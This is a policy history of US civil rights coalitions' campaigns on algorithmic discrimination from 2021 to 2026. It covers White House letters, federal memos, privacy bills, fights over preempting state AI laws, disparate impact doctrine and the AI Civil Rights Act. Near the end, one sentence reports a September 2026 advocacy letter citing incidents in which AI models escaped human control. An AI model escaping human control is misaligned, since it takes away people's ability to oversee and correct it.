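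The EEOC likewise announced an initiative on AI in hiring within months of the memo (EEOC 2021). Six groups, including the ACLU and Upturn, reviewed the commission's progress in ACLU's *EEOC priorities on automated systems and technological discrimination* (2024). They welcomed the new documents but pointed out that the commissioners had never voted on them. They argued that courts would be more likely to follow formal guidance and that employers would have more reason to obey it. A vote would also have made the documents harder to discard a year later.

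### From the Blueprint to binding rules

In October 2021 the Leadership Conference and more than 80 other organizations wrote to Susan Rice, who ran the White House Domestic Policy Council. They repeated the July letter's broad requests and added that federally funded programs should follow anti-discrimination law when they use AI. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Letter to Ambassador Rice on Civil Rights and AI* cites the article in which the science office's leaders had already proposed a "bill of rights" for AI, so this letter cannot have prompted the idea. The July letter came three months before the article, but the timing is the only link between them.

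A year later the science office published the result. White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) sets out five protections:

- Automated systems should be safe and effective.
- They should not discriminate.
- People should have control over data about them.
- People should know when a system is in use and how it affects them.
- People should be able to opt out where appropriate and reach a human who can fix a mistake.

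Several details match the groups' earlier demands, including tests for unequal results before and after a system is deployed, independent evaluation, and the option not to deploy a system.

The White House's *Listening to the American People* lists the Leadership Conference, the ACLU, Color of Change, EPIC, the Lawyers' Committee and Upturn among those officials met. EPIC was also one of six organizations that helped host the public panels, and Duarte spoke on one. The same list includes Google, Meta and the US Chamber of Commerce, and officials credited the public in general with a "central role" in shaping the document. Officials therefore acknowledged that the groups took part, but did not connect any clause to a particular group.

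The Blueprint was not binding, and it stated that it was not government policy and did not limit any lawful activity by the police or intelligence agencies. At an event recorded in the Brookings Institution's *Unpacking the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), Upturn's Harlan Yu called that exception extremely troubling because those are the fields where people most need protection. He still considered the Blueprint a major step forward, but said the test would be what agencies did with it.

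The groups had already suggested one way to give it force. In July 2022, a working group with the Leadership Conference as its contact sent ACLU's *Recommendations to the Interagency Policy Committee on AI and Equity* (2022) to the White House. The working group proposed that the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, issue a memo on how agencies buy and use AI. It also proposed banning the riskiest police technologies, such as predictive policing and facial recognition. As the working group noted, a 2020 law already required the budget office to write a memo on agencies' use of AI, so the eventual memo does not by itself show that the groups had influence.

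In the Leadership Conference's June 2023 letter, *Next Steps to Advance Equity and Civil Rights in Artificial Intelligence*, more than 60 organizations called for the budget office to make the Blueprint binding. The next month, the administration announced that it would issue an executive order on AI. In August, nine of the groups wrote in the Leadership Conference's *Letter to the White House on Forthcoming AI Executive Order* that budget office guidance alone would not be enough. They asked the president to bind all federal agencies, contractors and grant recipients to the Blueprint, with no exemption for law enforcement or national security, and proposed a White House council on AI.

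Axios' *The coming clash over AI executive orders* (2023) reported that business groups disputed the idea of a binding Blueprint. More than 60 organizations backed the idea in another letter in September.

In October, 16 Democratic lawmakers urged Biden to include the Blueprint in the order, and the Office of Senator Edward Markey (2023) said their request echoed the September letter. This directly acknowledged the groups, though it came from allies in Congress rather than the White House.

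Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It created a White House AI council and required the Office of Management and Budget to set minimum practices for government AI that affects people's rights or safety. Those practices were to draw partly on the Blueprint, but the order did not make the whole Blueprint binding.

In December 2023, the Leadership Conference and 38 other organizations commented on the budget office's draft memo. The ACLU, Color of Change, EPIC, the Lawyers' Committee and Upturn did not sign. The signers mostly argued against weakening the draft (Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, 2023). Their main concern was that each agency's chief AI officer could waive the safeguards, and they wanted waivers to expire, be public and be open to appeal.

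The final memo, M-24-10, appeared in March 2024. Agencies had until December 1 to test AI that affects people's rights, check it for discrimination, tell people when it contributed to a decision against them and offer human review. Otherwise they had to stop using it, unless they obtained a waiver or extension. The Center for American Progress noted that the memo presumed certain uses affect rights, including tenant screening and some types of facial recognition. Agencies also had to recertify waivers every year and publish summaries of them, which partly met the Leadership Conference's requests. The memo still exempted national security systems, and the police technologies that the working group wanted to ban remained legal.

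Donald Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, and in April the budget office replaced M-24-10 with a new memo, M-25-21. Agencies must still test "high-impact" AI, assess its effects and offer a way to appeal, but they no longer have separate duties to assess equity and reduce algorithmic discrimination.

### What a small group can ask for

In February 2024 Upturn, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Lawyers' Committee and seven other groups wrote to the Justice Department about carrying out Biden's order. The more than 80 signers of the letter to Rice had asked the White House to make civil rights a priority. The ten groups behind Upturn's *Letter to DOJ re* (2024) specified what enforcement agencies should do:

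- Publish a joint policy statement on how they decide whether algorithmic discrimination is unlawful.
- Build up the government's own capacity to test systems for discrimination.
- Look for ways to make companies test their systems regularly and search for less discriminatory alternatives.
- Require companies to collect demographic data for those tests.
- Meet outside groups every month to report on progress.

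A large coalition may struggle to make a demand like the one for demographic data. A lender cannot tell whether its model rejects more Black applicants unless it knows or estimates applicants' race. But privacy advocates generally want companies to collect less sensitive information, and people who have faced discrimination have reason to fear its misuse. The letter to Rice called demographic data essential for documenting discrimination but did not propose requiring companies to collect it. Upturn (2023) had made a similar request on its own the previous August, separately from the nine-group letter. The letters may also differ partly because Rice coordinated policy, while the Justice Department enforces the law.

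Sometime after April 2023, 41 groups, including the ACLU, EPIC and the Leadership Conference, sent the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Upturn's *Letter to the FTC on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security Rulemaking*. They proposed one rule declaring discrimination an unfair business practice and another requiring companies to take reasonable steps to find and fix algorithmic discrimination. The groups argued that limits on data collection would not be enough because they often exempt public records such as eviction filings. They called demographic testing necessary but did not ask the FTC to make companies collect the data for it.

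The FTC had proposed neither rule when the administration changed in January 2025. In April 2024, two months after the ten groups' letter, the Justice Department and other agencies issued a joint statement pledging to enforce existing law. The statement did not provide the detailed policy the groups had requested.

### The American Privacy Rights Act

Congress came closest to meeting the 2019 demand in 2022, with the American Data Privacy and Protection Act. The bill would have banned discriminatory uses of personal data and required large companies to assess their algorithms. A House committee approved it 53 to 2, but the full House never voted on it.

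Its successor, the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024, at first contained similar protections in Section 113. The section would have barred companies from using personal data in ways that denied people equal access to goods and services because of characteristics such as race, sex or disability. It would also have required large companies whose algorithms posed serious risks to assess the possible harm. The bill's sponsors removed these provisions in June 2024, days before the House Energy and Commerce Committee was due to debate and amend the bill.

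The Leadership Conference, the Lawyers' Committee and the ACLU led the response. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *More than 50 groups send letter to House Energy and Commerce leadership* lists 53 organizations that joined them. Color of Change and EPIC signed, but Upturn did not. In the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil Society Letter to House Energy and Commerce Committee Leadership* (2024), dated June 25, the signers demanded that the committee postpone its session and restore the provisions, and said the bill should not advance without them.

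Two days later the committee's Republican chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, canceled the session shortly before it was to begin. Opposition from House Republican leaders explains the cancellation better than the groups' letter requesting a postponement does. Those leaders could keep the bill from a floor vote and, unlike the groups, thought it went too far. Among other things, they disliked its private right of action, which would have let harmed individuals sue companies instead of relying on the government. The letter may still have mattered by making the weakened bill harder for Democrats to support. The committee never restored the provisions, and the bill expired when that Congress ended.

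The groups were less united on preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Both bills would have preempted many state privacy laws. EPIC and the Lawyers' Committee supported the 2022 bill anyway, because it offered protections that most states lacked. The ACLU has long argued that federal privacy law should set a minimum and let states go further. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had signed the July 2021 letter, objected to preemption in both bills. The 2024 letter does not mention preemption, which made it easier for groups with different views to sign.

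### The Design Labs and the Center

While pressing the government to regulate technology companies, the groups also talked to the companies in private. From July 2021 to March 2023, the Leadership Conference ran the Civil Rights Design Labs, a series of off-the-record discussions about hiring tools, lending, and data and surveillance in criminal justice. Some were with a single company, while others brought several companies together with advocates and researchers. The aim was for product teams to learn how their tools could harm people, and for advocates to learn how companies make decisions.

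The organizers acknowledged the limits of the talks in the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil Rights Dialogues for a More Responsible Tech Sector*. Companies were eager to talk, but "ready to talk does not mean ready to change", and follow-up was often slow. The employees who took part usually could not change a product themselves, and even a company's civil rights team might have little say over its engineers. Advocates often lacked the means to check whether a company had kept a promise. The organizers do not identify any product that a company changed because of the talks, and the promise of confidentiality makes it hard for anyone else to look for one.

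The Center for Civil Rights and Technology opened in September 2023, six months after the last Design Lab. It works on AI and privacy, the accountability of technology companies, and broadband access. The Center helped write the December 2023 comments on government AI. According to The Leadership Conference, the Center's first major event was a February 2024 meeting on AI regulation with congressional, regulatory and industry leaders.

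Maya Wiley, the Leadership Conference's president, attended the first of Senator Chuck Schumer's closed-door forums on AI on September 13, 2023, alongside Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's Sam Altman. Two weeks later she testified to the Senate Rules Committee about AI and elections. In May 2024, after the forums, Schumer and three colleagues published a policy roadmap that called for at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research and development. On discrimination, the roadmap mainly encouraged committees to consider whether existing law left gaps.

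## 2025 and 2026: defending state AI laws and disparate impact

After Trump returned to office in January 2025, the groups could no longer expect federal agencies to write the rules they wanted. They relied more on state AI laws and on the older federal doctrine of disparate impact. Trump and his allies in Congress tried to weaken both.

### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

On May 22, 2025, the House passed H.R. 1, a large tax and spending bill. One clause would have stopped states and local governments for ten years from enforcing almost any law regulating AI or automated decision systems. In June the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Republican Ted Cruz, revised the clause to make states choose between regulating AI and receiving federal broadband money. The ban was the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to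 Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), and White House technology advisers supported it.

The Leadership Conference and more than 50 other organizations, including the ACLU, Color of Change, EPIC, the Lawyers' Committee and Upturn, wrote to senators on June 12. The NAACP, the National Urban League and MediaJustice also signed. In 2017 MediaJustice, then called the Center for Media Justice, had attacked the NAACP and the National Urban League over net neutrality.

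In the letter, which the Leadership Conference published, the signers cited laws in Colorado, Washington and Virginia that require independent testing or accuracy standards for facial recognition. Without those laws, they argued, police could use untested systems and arrest the wrong people. They also warned that the phrase "automated decision systems" could cover almost anything a computer does, so the ban might block states from applying ordinary civil rights and consumer protection laws. They wanted the whole clause removed because it "cannot be saved through edits". The signers agreed that states should be free to legislate, but acknowledged that they were still debating many of the state bills among themselves.

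At the end of June, Cruz reached a compromise with Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn that would have cut the ban to five years and exempted some state laws. Blackburn then abandoned the deal and helped lead the effort to remove the clause. EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) reports that the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 at about 4:30 a.m. on July 1.

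Republican opposition explains this result better than the civil rights letter does. Republicans held the majority, so Democrats could not have removed the ban without some of them. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* lists the ban's opponents as including legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Some Republican senators valued their own states' AI laws and worried about losing the broadband grants, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025). Blackburn said she was concerned about children's online safety and consumer privacy, while the letter dealt mainly with discrimination.

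Some evidence suggests that outside groups mattered. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* says that the office of Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, released statements and letters from hundreds of organizations and elected officials in the last days of June. Cruz blamed the defeat partly on a teachers union leader and "radical left-wing groups". But he had an obvious reason to blame the left, and PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* noted that he left out the many Republican officials who had opposed him. The lopsided vote also exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz voted to remove the clause once his compromise had failed.

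### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption say a company selling the same product nationwide should not have to follow different rules in each state. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

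Opponents reply that the patchwork barely exists. In June 2026, more than 130 organizations told congressional leaders that states had passed very few laws that actually regulate AI and had deliberately made those laws compatible (Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*, 2026). CCIA's count of 131 laws does not settle this, because it does not show how many place duties on companies or conflict with one another.

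The civil rights groups also object that Congress has no protections of its own to replace the state laws. They want a national rule, provided states can go beyond it. Companies that want to follow a single rule would gain little from this.

The Center made this case to a House Judiciary subcommittee in a statement for the record. The hearing, on September 18, 2025, had the title "AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?" Alejandra Montoya-Boyer, who runs the Center, wrote to the subcommittee's leaders and asked them to enter the letter in the record. In it, The Leadership Conference (2025) listed five things federal law should require:

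- assessment of AI systems that make important decisions about people
- disclosure when such systems affect someone
- a way for people to seek redress
- privacy protections
- independent audits

A statement like this lets an organization give its views to a committee that has not called it as a witness. Congress publishes the text with the hearing's other documents, where staff and reporters can find it, but members cannot question the author and nobody has to respond. The letter therefore shows what the Center wanted, but not whether the subcommittee considered it.

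### The December 2025 executive order

Some congressional leaders next tried to put a broad ban on state AI laws into the annual defense bill, again without success. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from federal broadband money not meant for building networks.

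Eight civil rights organizations responded jointly, including the Leadership Conference, the NAACP, the National Urban League and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which published the response. They noted that the order singles out state laws against algorithmic discrimination. They argued that only an act of Congress can override state law, and that Trump had implicitly conceded this by telling his advisers to draft a legislative proposal. They also cited a poll in which 81% of voters agreed that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". That wording encourages agreement, and it describes the earlier ten-year ban rather than the order.

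The legal argument is strong against a president acting alone, but it is slightly too broad, because a federal agency's regulations can also override state law if Congress has given the agency that power. EPIC also ran its own campaign against the administration on this question. Its executive director, Alan Butler, criticized the order the day after Trump signed it, and argued in an op-ed three days later that a president cannot "eliminate" state laws.

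The White House published a proposal for national legislation in March 2026, and EPIC objected the same day. In July the FTC sought comment on a draft policy statement suggesting that federal rules could implicitly override a law like Colorado's AI Act. EPIC replied that the FTC "does not have the authority to preempt state law". Broadband Breakfast reported these events in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

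Colorado weakened its AI law before any court had ruled on whether the federal government could strike it down. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the 2024 act, one of the broadest state AI laws. In May 2026 the governor signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying people. EPIC complained that it dropped "many important safety and testing requirements".

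### The attack on disparate impact

In April 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to avoid using disparate impact as far as possible. That December the Justice Department repealed its main disparate impact regulations without taking public comment. The Center responded in January 2026 with a report by Chiraag Bains, a civil rights lawyer and former deputy director of Biden's Domestic Policy Council.

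Bains (2026), in *When Machines Discriminate*, argues that the doctrine matters especially for AI because few developers set out to discriminate. Companies also keep their data and models secret, so a rejected applicant could rarely prove intent anyway. A disparate impact case usually has three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group. In a hiring case, this means comparing the people selected with those who were qualified and available, not with the whole population. The difference must be too large to put down to chance.
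2. The defendant shows that the practice is necessary for a valid purpose, such as finding people who can do the job.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that another practice would serve the same purpose with less harm.

The Supreme Court recognized the doctrine in 1971, in a unanimous decision against Duke Power, a North Carolina utility. The company required a high school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for all but its lowest-paid jobs. These requirements excluded Black workers at much higher rates and were unrelated to job performance. In their 2020 hiring principles, the groups asked that the criteria used by hiring software also be related to the job.

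Trump's order rests on the argument that the threat of liability pushes employers to put racial balance in their workforce ahead of merit. Bains replies that unequal results alone do not break the law, since an employer with a good reason for a practice can generally keep it. But proving that reason in court is expensive, so a cautious company might change a useful test to avoid a lawsuit.

Bains stresses that a president cannot repeal the doctrine and that states and private plaintiffs can still enforce it. This is clearly right for employment, where Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991. It is less reassuring for programs that receive federal funds, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals cannot sue under the kind of disparate impact regulations the Justice Department has now repealed.

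The Leadership Conference's one-page companion, also titled *When Machines Discriminate* (2026), gives examples. Derek Mobley, a Black man with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday after more than 100 rejections through its hiring platform. The lender Upstart would have charged a hypothetical graduate of a historically Black college nearly $3,500 more on a five-year loan than a similar graduate of New York University. These examples show how discrimination could happen, but not how common it is.

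In September 2026 the Center published *Our Tech, Our Future*, a collection of essays by Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues on subjects including immigration surveillance, data centers and elections. Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC under Biden, advised employers to test hiring tools on their own data and to involve workers in choosing them. Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee wrote about the importance of state law. The ACLU's *Civil Rights in the Digital Age* (2026) lists Bains and Burrows among the speakers for its second annual AI summit, so the organizations share experts even when they run separate events.

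### The AI Civil Rights Act

On December 2, 2025, Senator Edward Markey and Representative Yvette Clarke reintroduced the AI Civil Rights Act, which Markey had first introduced in 2024. *Jayapal, Markey, Clarke, Lee Reintroduce AI Civil Rights Act* (2025), from Rep. Pramila Jayapal's office, lists the Leadership Conference, the ACLU, Color of Change, EPIC and the Lawyers' Committee as endorsers, but not Upturn.

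The reintroduced bill prohibits algorithmic discrimination, as the Lawyers' Committee's 2023 model bill does. In its statement on the reintroduction, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2025) said that the sponsors acted "in partnership with" it. In a conversation later published as Hendrix's *The Fight for Civil Rights in the Age of AI* (2026), Montoya-Boyer said that the Center and the Lawyers' Committee had worked hard on the bill. These statements are good evidence that the Lawyers' Committee helped shape the bill, but they do not establish who wrote the text or whether the sponsors started from the model.

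The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025) would cover algorithms that make or influence important decisions in fields such as jobs, housing, credit, health care, policing and elections. The bill would bar companies that develop or use these algorithms from letting them cause an unjustified disparate impact.

The bill's test of what is unjustified resembles the one Bains describes, but it would also let plaintiffs challenge an algorithm as a whole unless the company proved that its parts can be analyzed separately. In an employment case, plaintiffs normally have to identify the particular practice that caused the disparity, which is hard to do with secret software.

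Companies would have several other duties:

- Before releasing or using an algorithm, they must judge whether it could plausibly cause harm. If so, they must hire an independent auditor to evaluate it. If not, they must send their finding to the FTC.
- Every year, a company using an algorithm must check whether it has caused harm, and hire an auditor if it has.
- They must notify people about the algorithm in plain language, in no more than 500 words.
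- They must let people appeal an AI-based decision to a human, as GBH's *Markey reintroduces legislation to combat bias in artificial intelligence* (2025) explains.

The bill would bar anyone who worked on the algorithm, or who has a financial interest in it beyond the audit fee, from auditing it. But the company first decides whether harm is plausible, so it could avoid an audit by judging carelessly or dishonestly. A developer that lacks demographic data must describe how it tested for discrimination without it. In 2024, Upturn and its allies had wanted the government to make companies collect this data.

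The FTC, state officials and individuals could all enforce the law. A person who won a lawsuit could receive the greater of $15,000 per violation or three times the damages. Companies could not use arbitration clauses signed before a dispute to keep people out of court. States could pass stronger laws, since the bill would set only a minimum, as Whitford (2025) reported in *US Democrats condemn state regulation preemption at AI civil rights bill relaunch*.

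The bill has not advanced in Congress. By September 2026, the House version had 30 sponsors, all Democrats, and no committee had acted on it since its introduction, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025).

### The July 2026 letter

House Democrats had meanwhile set up a commission to develop their own AI policy. On July 16, 2026, the Leadership Conference and 29 other organizations wrote to its three co-chairs, one of whom, Valerie Foushee, already sponsored the AI Civil Rights Act. The Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights Letter to House Democratic AI Commission* (2026) asks for much of what is in that bill, without naming it: disparate impact liability for developers and users of AI, mandatory bias testing, independent audits, privacy protections and a private right of action. The signers also asked the commission to reject any preemption language.

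They also made a newer demand, for money to retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI. Several unions signed, including the AFL-CIO, the main US labor federation. The signers argued that Black and Latino workers and others from historically disadvantaged groups are more likely to hold jobs that AI could replace.

The letter cites three polls to show that the public wants regulation. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 81% of people feared that AI would lead to uses of their personal information that made them uncomfortable. Consumer Reports found in 2024 that 78% would support a law on how companies handle personal data. In the most relevant poll, which the Center conducted with Voss Research and Strategy, 75% supported making companies prove that AI used for decisions about jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate. None of these results measures support for preemption or disparate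 impact liability, or how much either issue would matter to people when voting.

Color of Change and the Lawyers' Committee signed, but the ACLU, EPIC and Upturn are not listed. Their absence is weak evidence of disagreement, because the ACLU and EPIC had endorsed the AI Civil Rights Act seven months earlier and were both fighting preemption separately that summer, and Upturn had signed the 2025 letter against the ten-year ban. The NAACP is not listed either, although it had joined the response to Trump's order in December.

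The commission may not have needed much persuading on preemption. On June 4, in the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft* (2026), it had already rejected a bipartisan draft bill that would have overridden state laws. It said that it had worked for months with civil society organizations and others, and that many of them shared its view. The commission thus acknowledged the influence of outside groups in general, but the July letter came six weeks after the decision and could not have caused it.

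### Common ground with AI safety groups

One signer of the July letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation, works mainly on the dangers of advanced AI. Two months later it joined 19 other organizations in a letter to Senate leaders. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the other signers warned of "catastrophic and plausibly existential risks" and cited recent incidents in which AI models had escaped human control. The two letters overlap on audits and state laws, but they have different aims:

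| | Leadership Conference letter, July 2026 | Americans for Responsible Innovation letter, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main concerns | Discrimination and job losses | Catastrophic risks from advanced AI |
| Main demand | Disparate impact liability and other civil rights safeguards | Binding safety standards set by the government |
| Independent audits | Check for unequal results in housing, jobs and other fields | Check advanced models and how companies develop them |
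| State laws | No preemption language | A federal minimum that states can exceed |
| Organizations | 30 | 20 |

Only Americans for Responsible Innovation, Demand Progress Action and Public Citizen signed both. The Leadership Conference, the ACLU, Color of Change, EPIC, the Lawyers' Committee and Upturn did not sign the September letter, though Consumer Reports and Public Knowledge, two founding members of the Table, did.

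The September letter does not mention discrimination. An audit that checks whether a model could help someone launch a cyberattack would not show whether a landlord's screening software rejects too many Black tenants. The two sides' cooperation so far is narrow, and it is strongest where both want to stop Congress from weakening state laws.

### Federal bills at the end of 2026

Their main target in 2026 was the draft bill that the House commission had rejected. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote it. The draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The ACLU opposed it the day it appeared, warning that states could lose the power to enforce even antidiscrimination requirements against AI developers.

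On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers of models whose training takes more than 10^26 computing operations. It would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. States could still enforce general laws and regulate the employers, landlords and others who use AI. On November 19 Trahan announced a further change that would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one.

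The change addresses much of the objection to the original draft, and it resembles the minimum standard in the AI Civil Rights Act. It may not satisfy the signers of the July letter, who opposed any preemption language. Much depends on who decides whether a state law is more protective. EPIC's argument about the limits of presidential power would not apply, because Congress can override state law. The bill deals with the safety of the largest models, so it would not give the groups the protections against discrimination they seek.

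The Leadership Conference and eight other groups also object to part of a cryptocurrency bill, the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act. In September they told Senate leaders that this part would exempt financial firms from important consumer and civil rights protections while they test AI on customers.

Any of these bills that has not become law by early January 2027 will expire with the current Congress. Supporters of the AI Civil Rights Act would then have to reintroduce it, this time in a House with a Democratic majority.
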